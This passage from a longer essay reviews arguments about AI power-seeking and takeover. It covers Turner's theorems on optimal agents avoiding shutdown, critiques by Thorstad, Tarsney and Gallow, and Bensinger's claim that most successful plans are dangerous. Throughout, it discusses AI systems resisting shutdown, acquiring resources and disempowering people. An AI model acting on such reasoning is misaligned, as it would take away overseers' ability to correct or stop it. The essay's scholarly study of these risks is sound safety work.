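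This is the AI version of dividing a project among many firms. Something still has to join the parts. If people do it, they can refuse a step, but they will slow the work down. If another service does it, with authority to place orders and respond to setbacks, the whole collection is executing a reactive plan, even if no single part looks like an agent.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people toward letting AI act. Waiting for a person to approve every step is slow, so firms that remove the person will tend to win. He also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and what to compute next should learn more than one that can't. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the usual case for danger and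 then looks for weaknesses in it, lists economic value first among the reasons to expect goal-directed systems. Gwern's forecast about what people would build has held up rather well. The robot controller and the Sokoban player both put a language model in a loop where it can act and see the results.

That argument is about incentives, though, and doesn't show that tools can't do hard work. People could read the proofs in OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and decide what to do next, much as Karnofsky's driver does with a map.

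Karnofsky has changed how he talks about AI since 2012. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he writes about AI systems "aiming" toward states of the world. He admits that this language can sound as if people expect AIs to have human motives "and perhaps evil grins", but he thinks it is useful anyway.

### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Nate Soares of MIRI defended this sort of language in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). The behaviourist sense concerns only what a system does: it wants an outcome if it keeps turning back toward that outcome when obstacles get in the way. Long tasks always produce unforeseen obstacles, so a system that gets diverted by each one will not finish. Soares concluded that AI systems will show more of this behaviour as they get better at long tasks, whatever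 they are like inside.

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett developed the argument in more detail in 2024. They considered AI systems able to do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody knows the steps to a cure for cancer, so people can only specify the task by its result. The obstacles are also so varied that working out a response when one appears takes far less computation than preparing every response beforehand. Prepared responses may not help against an entirely new kind of obstacle either. Gillen and Barnett therefore expect any AI capable of such work to behave, at least roughly, as though it chose its actions for their consequences.

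They also give a definition. A goal is consequentialist, in their sense, if the early actions reveal almost nothing more about it once the later state of the world is known:

$$I(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a$ stands for the early actions, $s$ for a run of later states, $g$ for the goal as the AI represents it and $\epsilon$ for some small number. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The wish in the Outcome Pump story is of this kind, because how well it came true depends on the mother's distance from the building and not on her route. A rule against using explosives is not of this kind, because checking it requires looking at what somebody did along the way.

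Gillen and Barnett don't expect real systems to be pure cases. They allow for constraints on behaviour and say that a capable AI need not pursue its goal by any means necessary. This makes their conclusion more modest than the one the time machine suggests, and easier to defend. To argue that we should expect catastrophe, they also need to claim that training would give the AI the wrong goals and constraints.

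Chess programs show that a system may "want" things only in a very narrow sense. A strong program recovers from repeated setbacks on the board but does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, because it searches only over chess moves. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI scientist could be similar if people selected its outputs for scientific merit and never for their effects on the world. The usual reply is that the search has to stay inside its domain, which is hard to arrange for a system capable of science. OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that this may be manageable, at least in mathematics.

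### The rule that does the choosing

Suppose someone could ask any of these imaginary machines for fast whole-brain emulation. An Outcome Pump on gentle settings would mostly favour the ways people might have built it anyway. The paperclip machine, converted to produce emulations as soon as possible, would output whichever plan worked fastest. Bensinger's button would probably execute a short plan. These plans and their death tolls could differ greatly, even though the request is the same and none of the machines has malice or inner experience. So a plan can be deadly without either, but how likely that is depends on the process that selects the plan, which is why Turner insists that the argument can't leave that process out.

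## Why many different goals favour gaining power

Instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps help with almost any goal, is the usual reason for expecting AI systems to choose plans that gain power. For example, a machine that makes coffee and a machine that proves theorems both need to stay switched on until they finish. If this idea is right, people can partly predict what a planner will do without knowing its goal.

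"The Basic AI Drives" (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the idea well known. The LessWrong post *P₂B* combines their lists of convergent aims. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to stay in existence, keep its goal unchanged, acquire resources and use them efficiently, improve its own thinking and develop better technology. The post treats all of these as ways of getting more or better planning toward the goal, though it concedes that this may be true by definition because it defines planning so broadly.

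Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about whether the best plans for many different goals involve gaining power. Bensinger's premise 2 is about all the plans that would achieve one goal, fast whole-brain emulation. The fastest route to nearly every goal might begin with taking over the world's computers, even if most of the workable plans for emulation needed only one ordinary laboratory. So proving instrumental convergence would not show what most successful plans for a single goal are like. It would bear more directly on planners that search hard for the best plan, whatever their goal.

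### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner, who attacked the argument from plans in 2026, had earlier helped to produce the best-known mathematics in favour of instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to clarify a dispute. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other researchers thought that such worries came from picturing machines as people.

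The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Rewards further in the future may count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be optimal for most possible reward functions.

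They define the power of a state $s$ as an agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many things it might want:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an optimal agent expects to collect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

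Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

Power in this sense means having options, and it need not involve other people. For example, Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves the agent with fewer options.

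### A robot with four places to end up

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with three rooms. It can't stay in the corridor, but it can stay in any one of the rooms permanently. Each of the four possible final states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there is no chance of a tie.

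If the robot's reward depends only on where it ends up, it goes to the place with the highest reward. Each of the four places, including shutdown, is equally likely to be that one, so the robot avoids shutdown for 3/4 of reward assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove this kind of result by counting permutations, without assuming any particular distribution. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In each of those six, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the three rooms would send the robot to that room instead, so eighteen arrangements favour a room and six favour shutdown. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it holds for most rearrangements of any given one.

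Their first paper proved only that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They suspected that the margin would grow with the number of options, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. With $n$ lasting states on one side and shutdown on the other, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the arrangements favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while surviving keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Even with only 999 such outcomes, at least 99.9% of the arrangements would favour survival.

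The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on patience. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare the shutdown state with the corridor and choose each for half the reward assignments. Shutdown is one of four places where the robot can settle, and settling in any of them rules out the other three. A patient robot therefore avoids settling in any particular room for 3/4 of reward assignments, just as it avoids shutdown.

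Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Real tasks are rarely like that, and trained policies are rarely optimal. In some environments, gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They also write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power would disempower others.

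### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that many agents less ambitious than maximisers also tend to gain power. Their results depend on whether someone can redirect the agent by changing a parameter, such as the reward it responds to. They call a decision rule *retargetable* if, for every setting of the parameter that leads to the smaller set of outcomes, at least one rearrangement of that setting leads to the larger set. The more such rearrangements there are, the stronger the tendency.

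Suppose the robot at the junction accepts any place with a reward of at least 3 and picks at random among the acceptable ones. Two places always qualify. Shutdown is one of them in half of the 24 arrangements, and the robot then chooses it half the time, so it shuts down in 1/4 of cases, just as the maximiser does. A robot that chose the lowest reward would also shut down in 1/4 of cases. Each of these rules depends only on the rewards, so across the 24 arrangements it selects all four places equally often. Accepting any good-enough option doesn't by itself remove the tendency to avoid shutdown, though other ways of limiting optimisation may still be useful as safeguards.

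The theorem doesn't cover every rule. A robot that always shuts down, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable. A robot that moves at random may not show the tendency either, because choosing random actions is different from choosing a random outcome and then working toward it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel randomly and driving to a random destination.

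Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of deadly rooms. They argue that DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures can't send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might stay in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, but leave to find a sword if someone swaps the values. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect. If so, the agents of 2022 were too weak to show the tendency to gain power.

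However, these results don't directly show how a trained AI would behave. The parameter in the Montezuma example is the reward used in training, and the paper warns in a footnote that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue that reward. The paper only speculates that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind pass too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

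1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but Thorstad points out that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. The third claim requires far more than the second. Most people want some money, but few would rob for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

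The first claim also needs clarifying. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, we need a baseline to compare against, as we do for optimisation power.

The best reply to the bank example is that Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, and an AI's other values could push it the opposite way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that care about their own actions as well as results. He suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Extra values would then make the agent harder to predict, but not more restrained on average.

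Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because he thinks language models gain a good understanding of morality from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a system wouldn't misread the request as badly as the machines in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about how the system would act, since a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else when it has tools and a hard task.

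The third claim is the hardest to defend. Thorstad notes that an AI could have slightly wrong values without being dangerous, for example by caring a little too much about people drinking green tea. A defender can reply that goals differ in how much extra power helps achieve them. Somebody who wants one working brain emulation needs a certain amount of computing and gains little from a hundred times more, while somebody who wants as many emulations as possible can always use more. Catastrophic levels of power-seeking are therefore more plausible in agents with open-ended goals, or in agents that would do anything for a slightly better chance of success. But a defender would still have to argue that trained AI systems will be like this, and Turner's theorems don't help show that.

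Thorstad also objects that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. An agent that resisted shutdown because it wanted to save the whales would count as seeking power in Turner's sense. This is true, so the theorems don't show that an agent would have a motive to harm anybody. They still matter because the obvious remedy for an AI with bad goals is to switch it off, and a general tendency to resist shutdown would make that remedy unreliable when people needed it.

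Whether one agent's power leaves others worse off depends on the situation. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping that another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything by it. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent has the power to get its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. This would presumably be the case for an AI with unusual goals that shared the world with people.

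### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument against its own conclusion. He imagines engineers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, each reachable from all the others. An agent that enters can move between these states, which might be internal processes such as counting sheep, but can never leave the network.

Suppose the robot could settle in any of nine states in Dreamland or three in the rooms. If the rewards for all twelve states are independent, the robot prefers Dreamland for 9/12, or 3/4, of reward assignments, the same share that previously favoured avoiding shutdown.

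Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the argument with two bad options. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about it. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but he thinks it abandons the argument from counting states, because if nine similar states deserve no more weight than one, the number of states can't show that agents will avoid shutdown.

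A defender should probably take the second option and admit that it has a drawback. People build AI systems to do things in the outside world, which stays the same whichever flock of sheep the robot counts. A goal about the outside world would therefore give all nine dream states the same reward. They would then count as a single place, and the robot would avoid Dreamland for 3/4 of reward assignments, as it did with shutdown.

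This reply seems right to me for most goals that anyone would train into an AI. But it relies on knowing something about those goals, which the permutations were supposed to make unnecessary. The rooms need the same treatment, because three rooms that differed only in the colour of their wallpaper shouldn't count as three either. The theorem's numbers depend on how we divide up the outcomes, just as the number of bits for opening a safe depends on how we list its settings. So it is reasonable to conclude from the theorems that survival usually leaves open more of the differences that goals are about, but a figure such as 99.9% means much less.

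### What permuted goals reveal about a trained agent

Even if the list of outcomes is right, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky to be honest or that he could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping gets the highest number in only a quarter of the arrangements. By the same arithmetic as for the robot, 3/4 of them favour a crime, yet adding these two options has hardly made Thorstad more likely to commit one.

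He draws the same lesson for AI, arguing that a system that learns values, even imperfectly, from a reasonably well-chosen environment doesn't get them by shuffling numbers. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but added that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward power-seeking.

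A rough calculation supports Thorstad here. Singling out shutdown from a thousand equally likely outcomes takes only about ten bits of information, and training supplies vastly more. The number of ways to go wrong is therefore not much of an obstacle if the training data are relevant to the choice.

The reply to Thorstad is that training may not settle how a system behaves in many of the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to gain control over the people in charge, because they would be rare or missing in training. His comparison with his own honesty is also weak if Bensinger is right that raising an AI like a child would not reproduce the machinery of a human brain. When training leaves a choice open, the fact that many different goals favour gaining power is a reason not to assume that the system will choose safely, though it doesn't establish how likely a dangerous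 choice is.

### How much survives under weaker assumptions

Turner's results rest on a specific model, so philosophers have asked what still holds if one assumes only that an agent is rational and has random desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open later. But he doesn't find a general bias toward power. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

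These biases can conflict. In a discussion of a draft, a reader suggested a case in which early steps would give the agent more control later. Gallow answered that those steps also left more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He added that critics would most naturally object to how he assigned probabilities to desires, and he invited them to propose a better way.

The preference for keeping options open that Gallow describes is close to what Turner means by power. Resources are mostly useful for what they let an agent do later, so a fair test has to involve several steps, and this preference should matter a lot in such a test. Gallow's argument is a stronger objection to the step from keeping options open to removing people. An agent that liked having options might well want to keep a civilisation around. But an agent with one overriding goal values only the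 options that serve that goal, and the risk that people would interfere could outweigh their usefulness to it.

Other philosophers dispute even the claim that an agent has reason to preserve its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The usual reply, which Tarsney outlines, is that an agent making paperclips can expect fewer of them if it later stops wanting any, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Whichever side is right, an agent would still have reasons to gather resources.

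Tarsney offers the most careful defence of the thesis. He represents an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) it could bring about, and counts a wider set as more power. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose preferences are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out only complete indifference.

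Tarsney proves that the random agent, choosing between two positions, is more likely than not to pick the one that offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. If the wider set of lotteries extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent picks the position with the wider set with probability 1. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually bring about the same one by doing nothing. New information also fits if the agent gives up nothing to get it, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit only with considerable idealisation.

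Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney shows that in such cases no measure of power can predict every choice. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, can expect 1 from the first position and only 5/6 from the second. An agent that values just one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't say which a random agent would probably choose without knowing more about how its preferences arise.

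Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends with no downside, of course it helps. Tarsney replies that his results also concern the risks an agent would take. Suppose a robot could expect a value of 0.5 where it is and 0.75 if it gained more power, while a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It would try to gain power as long as the chance of failure was below one in three. If it could already expect 0.7, it would try only if that chance was below one in fifteen.

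This is why Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. By almost any standard, having such power is at least nearly as good as any alternative, so the options are mostly no longer hard to compare. An agent might still not seek such power if its prospects were already excellent or the attempt had serious downsides. But Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

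Tarsney expects the instrumental convergence thesis to predict much less in a world where many powerful parties hold each other in check. Nobody there could come close to absolute power, and trying for it would be risky and would mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Bensinger expects STEM-level AGI to have a sudden lead, which is much closer to the case where Tarsney's result is strong. Instrumental convergence therefore isn't fully independent support for Bensinger's conclusion, because much of its force depends on that lead, which he has to argue for separately.

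## Whether most successful plans are dangerous

Premise 2 of Bensinger's argument is that most plans that would achieve a single goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, involve gathering resources and removing threats. A plan is "dangerous" here if it takes control of far more than an ordinary project would and leaves people unable to stop it, whether or not it kills anyone.

### What "most" means for an infinite list

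Counting can't settle whether most successful plans are dangerous, because there are infinitely many dangerous ones and infinitely many safe ones. Adding a step that does nothing, for example, turns any plan into a new one. In an infinite list, proportions depend on the order. Half of the whole numbers are odd when listed in the usual order. But a list with two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on) also includes every whole number, and two thirds of the numbers on it are odd. So "most successful plans are dangerous" has no definite meaning without a probability distribution, a rule that gives each plan a share of the total probability.

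Bensinger's distribution weights plans by length. He doesn't give a formula, but the usual one halves a plan's weight for every extra bit in its description. A plan $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability that his button runs a dangerous plan is then

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{success})=\frac{\sum_{p\in D}2^{-\ell(p)}}{\sum_{p\in S}2^{-\ell(p)}}$$

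where $S$ is the set of successful plans and $D$ contains the dangerous ones among them. The language has to mark where each plan ends, so that no complete plan is also the beginning of a longer one. Otherwise the weights could add up to infinity, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and together they would weigh 1 for every length $n$.

### Bits that have to be right

In the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's list, the reader who suggested that takeover plans might be more complicated also tried to work out why Bensinger expected most successful plans to be dangerous. Perhaps a plan that seizes everything leaves so little to chance that many slight variations would also work, while a harmless plan works only if its details are right. Dangerous plans would then make up a larger share of the successful plans. The reader agreed that this can happen whenever a plan makes its outcome nearly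 certain. But if those plans are longer, length weighting reduces their share, and knowing only that a plan succeeds doesn't tell us which effect is bigger.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has real ones. Suppose there is one safe plan, 1,000 bits long, and every dangerous plan is 1,020 bits long. Each dangerous plan is then about a millionth as likely as the safe one, since $2^{-20}$ is roughly one in a million. If there are $2^{25}$ dangerous plans (about 34 million), together they are 32 times as likely as the safe plan, and the button runs a dangerous plan 97% of the time. If there are only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, the safe plan is 1,024 times as likely as all of them combined. The odds are even at $2^{20}$ dangerous plans.

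*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a LessWrong discussion of length weighting, points out that any dead code (instructions with no effect) that fits into a short program also fits into a long one. Padding plans with steps that have no effect therefore multiplies the number of safe and dangerous plans alike and leaves the odds unchanged.

The variants that do matter come from choices that a plan could make either way and still succeed. A dangerous plan with 25 such yes-or-no choices has $2^{25}$ variants, and only the other 995 of its 1,020 bits have to be right. With ten such choices, 1,010 bits have to be right. The safe plan needs 1,000, which is more than the dangerous plan needs in the first case and fewer than it needs in the second. The comparison therefore depends on which kind of plan has fewer bits that must be right. The LessWrong discussion makes a similar point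 about mathematical functions, describing having many possible codes as another way for a function to be simple.

This makes length weighting less arbitrary than it looks. If all strings of 5,000 bits are treated as equally likely, and whatever comes after the end of a plan is ignored, a plan that needs 995 correct bits still gets a share of $2^{-995}$, because the remaining bits can be anything. According to *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, weighting all programs below some maximum length equally barely differs from the usual length weighting.

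It is harder to say which kind of plan needs fewer correct bits. A plan to take over the world's computers has to describe, at least in outline, a lot of work that an ordinary laboratory can skip. But a plan can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. An instruction to keep buying and building until the emulation runs is shorter than one that also requires staying within a budget and getting permission from the people affected. A spending limit might add only about twenty bits, but a full account of what people would object to could add a great many, as Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump was meant to show. A plan small enough to leave most of the world alone wouldn't need such an account. The reader's objection is therefore stronger against plans for a deliberate takeover than against projects that grow because the plan doesn't limit them.

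### The choice of language

The length of a plan depends on the language it is written in. For general-purpose programming languages, the invariance theorem limits this effect. A programmer can write an interpreter for one language in another and put it in front of any program, so translation adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program is. This is good enough for a lot of theory, where a fixed number of bits becomes negligible as programs get longer. It is much less helpful here, because an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits and a difference of 20 was decisive in the example.

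Suppose that each dangerous plan uses 40 of its 1,020 bits to describe how to take control of other people's computers, and that a second language has a built-in command for this that takes only 10 bits. Each dangerous plan now takes 990 bits. The 1,024 dangerous variants, which the safe plan outweighed by 1,024 to 1 in the first language, now outweigh it by about a million to one. A language with a short command for getting someone's consent could shift the odds toward safe plans.

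Bensinger specifies "any extant formal language", which rules out languages invented to favor one side of the argument. Python, for example, has no built-in command for seizing computers or for obtaining consent. But "any" also makes his claim stronger, because dangerous plans must then dominate in every existing language. Their lead must be large enough to remain when plans are translated from one language to another, and he doesn't estimate how large it is.

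Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who disputes much of the case for catastrophe, asked in the comments on Bensinger's list which distribution Bensinger had in mind. If Bensinger literally meant formal languages that exist today, Pope wanted to know why sampling from them should be a good description of how neural networks learn, and why it should describe them better than it describes human learning. He pointed out that any process for producing plans can be described as random sampling with some set of weights. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify the weights, because calling a planner random doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

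### What short successful plans would contain

The thought experiment also needs a deadline. If people will eventually invent fast emulation anyway, the invention will happen after almost any plan, including gibberish or a plan to do nothing. Bensinger presumably means plans that cause the invention, not plans that merely come before it. Even so, a plan to endow a research institute might lead to fast emulation in fifty years, and that plan could be short and harmless.

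A commenter on Turner's essay set a tighter condition, considering only programs that are followed within one month by the existence of mind-uploading devices. This rules out doing nothing, but also the slow, modest plans that seem most likely to be safe. The danger of successful plans must therefore depend partly on how soon they have to succeed.

Another commenter on Bensinger's list agreed that most short successful plans would turn out badly, but gave a reason that makes them less informative about real AI. The commenter expected such plans to consist of an instruction to run some sketchy Python program on a cluster of computers and then do what it says. A program that learns and searches can be much shorter than the science it goes on to discover, so the shortest route to emulation might be to build a powerful AI and leave the rest to it. The commenter thought that this made the argument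 mostly circular. It was supposed to explain why powerful AI is dangerous, but the dangerous plans already had a powerful AI inside them. (The commenter expected that AI to take over the world, though not necessarily to kill everybody.)

Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. He still thinks the core problem is that most short plans for very hard tasks kill us, whether directly or by building an AI that builds another AI. He also prefers to talk about sequences of actions instead of programs, because people tend to think of a dangerous program as a lion that can't hurt anyone while it stays in its cage. If the danger is described as being in the actions, they are less likely to assume that a plan is safe as long as humans carry it out.

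Bensinger is right that an extra step doesn't make the argument circular, but the step matters more than his reply suggests. If a plan works by building an AI, what happens to people afterwards depends on that AI's goals. Premise 2 was supposed to avoid assumptions about an AI's goals. For these plans, it relies on the older thesis that many different goals favour gaining power, so it has the same weaknesses as that thesis.

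### Plans that only probably work

The arithmetic so far assumed that every plan on the list was certain to work. Nobody choosing a plan has that certainty, and the reader who objected about length noted that dangerous plans would get a larger share of the weight if each plan's chance of success counted too. For instance, someone might draw a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn, then run it and count it only if it works. If $s(p)$ is the chance that plan $p$ works, its weight becomes $2^{-\ell(p)}\,s(p)$.

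Suppose the safe plan works half the time and the dangerous ones work 99% of the time. With $2^{25}$ variants, the dangerous plans' lead grows from 32:1 to about 63:1. With $2^{10}$ variants, the safe plan's lead shrinks from 1,024:1 to about 517:1. Doubling a plan's chance of success offsets only one extra bit of length. With $2^{10}$ variants, the dangerous plans would lead only if the safe plan worked less than about one time in a thousand.

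The result changes if the selection is more demanding. If a plan has to work in eleven independent simulations before anyone accepts it, the safe plan passes about once in 2,000 attempts, while a dangerous plan passes about nine times in ten. The dangerous plans are then ahead by 1.8 to 1, even with only 1,024 variants. A planner that always takes the plan with the highest chance of success picks a dangerous one, however long the plan is and however few variants there are.

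The reader suspected that Bensinger was implicitly assuming a planner of this last kind, and thought all the danger seemed to come from that assumption. An AI might instead take the first plan that looks good enough. Whether that plan was dangerous would be an empirical question about the AI's biases, and the reader found it odd to be so confident of the answer in advance.

### Turner's objection

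Turner made a similar complaint in his January 2026 essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He begins with a remark by the writer Zack M. Davis that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and the possible plans, not about AI psychology. He treats Bensinger's thought experiment as a more detailed version of the same idea. Turner thinks "instrumental convergence" is the wrong name for this idea because it is about most *plans*, not most *goals*, so he calls it success-conditioned convergence.

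He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithms. He argues that both kinds of convergence depend on it. He doesn't claim that advanced AI would be safe, or that it wouldn't tend to choose dangerous plans.

Turner accepts that reality limits what a planner can do. He imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to apples, and a one-way door at the other end leads to bananas. No way of thinking will let him eat both fruits in the time he has, but which door he goes through, if any, depends on him.

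In his account, a planner is a function that receives the set of possible plans and returns one of them. He argues that people who locate the danger in the task itself are implicitly assuming this function:

$$f_{\text{pure-success}}(\text{Plans})=\underset{p\,\in\,\text{Plans}}{\arg\max}\;\text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

It returns the plan most likely to succeed. Turner compares it with a second function, $f_{\text{safe-success}}$, which has to satisfy a safety constraint as well. (He assumes for the sake of argument that the constraint is correct.) This planner never returns a dangerous plan, but it may have to settle for a lower chance of success. The *alignment tax* is the difference:

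$$\text{tax}=\max_{p\,\in\,\text{Plans}}\text{SuccessProbability}(p)\;-\max_{p\,\in\,\text{Safe plans}}\text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

If the best dangerous plan works 99% of the time and the best safe plan works half the time, the tax is 49 percentage points. Turner says that the size of the tax is a fact about reality, but whether an AI would refuse to pay it is a fact about its psychology. With the plans from the earlier example, everything else depends on the rule for choosing:

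| Rule for choosing a plan | With $2^{25}$ dangerous variants | With $2^{10}$ dangerous variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, weighted by length, as if every plan were certain to work | Dangerous, 32 to 1 | Safe, 1,024 to 1 |
| Random draw, weighted by length and chance of success | Dangerous, 63 to 1 | Safe, 517 to 1 |
| Highest chance of success | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Highest chance of success among safe plans | Safe | Safe |

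Turner also considers the case where the tax is as high as it can be. There is then no safe way to succeed, and trying is dangerous whatever the planner is like. His example is the task of torturing everyone forever. He says neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks the goals they discuss are like this.

If the tax is zero, some safe plan is as likely to work as any dangerous one. Turner concludes that any remaining danger comes entirely from the planner. The pure success-seeker still isn't safe, because nothing in its rule favours the best safe plan when it ties with the best dangerous one.

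Between these extremes, the planner's psychology determines whether it will trade some chance of success for safety, whether it is willing to lie, and which kinds of plan it considers next. Turner contrasts Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro with "MechaHitler", the name xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might refuse a dangerous plan that was likely to succeed, and keep looking until it found a safe one that also worked. Turner thinks MechaHitler would be less likely to do this.

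The alignment tax doesn't depend on how many dangerous plans there are. A pure success-seeker chooses the most reliable plan, safe or dangerous, even if it is only slightly more reliable than the rest and plans of the other kind outnumber it by a million to one. So if Turner is right about the planner that Bensinger has in mind, it hardly matters whether most plans are dangerous. The proportion matters for planners that come across plans more or less at random and stop at one that seems good enough.

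Turner's measure also leaves out how hard a plan is to find. He mentions that safe plans might be harder to find or more complicated, but the tax measures only how much less likely they are to succeed. If a safe plan worked as well as any other but had 40 more bits that must be right, the tax would be zero. A blind search would still need about a trillion times as many tries to find it, which would matter to developers racing their competitors.

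Someone could defend Bensinger by arguing that companies will build pure success-seekers because such systems are more profitable. Turner replies in a footnote that this is an argument about economic competition and the trade-off between safety and success, so it still requires reasoning about AI psychology. He thinks someone could validly conjecture a weaker claim, that optimising hard for success might by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many plans are unsafe.

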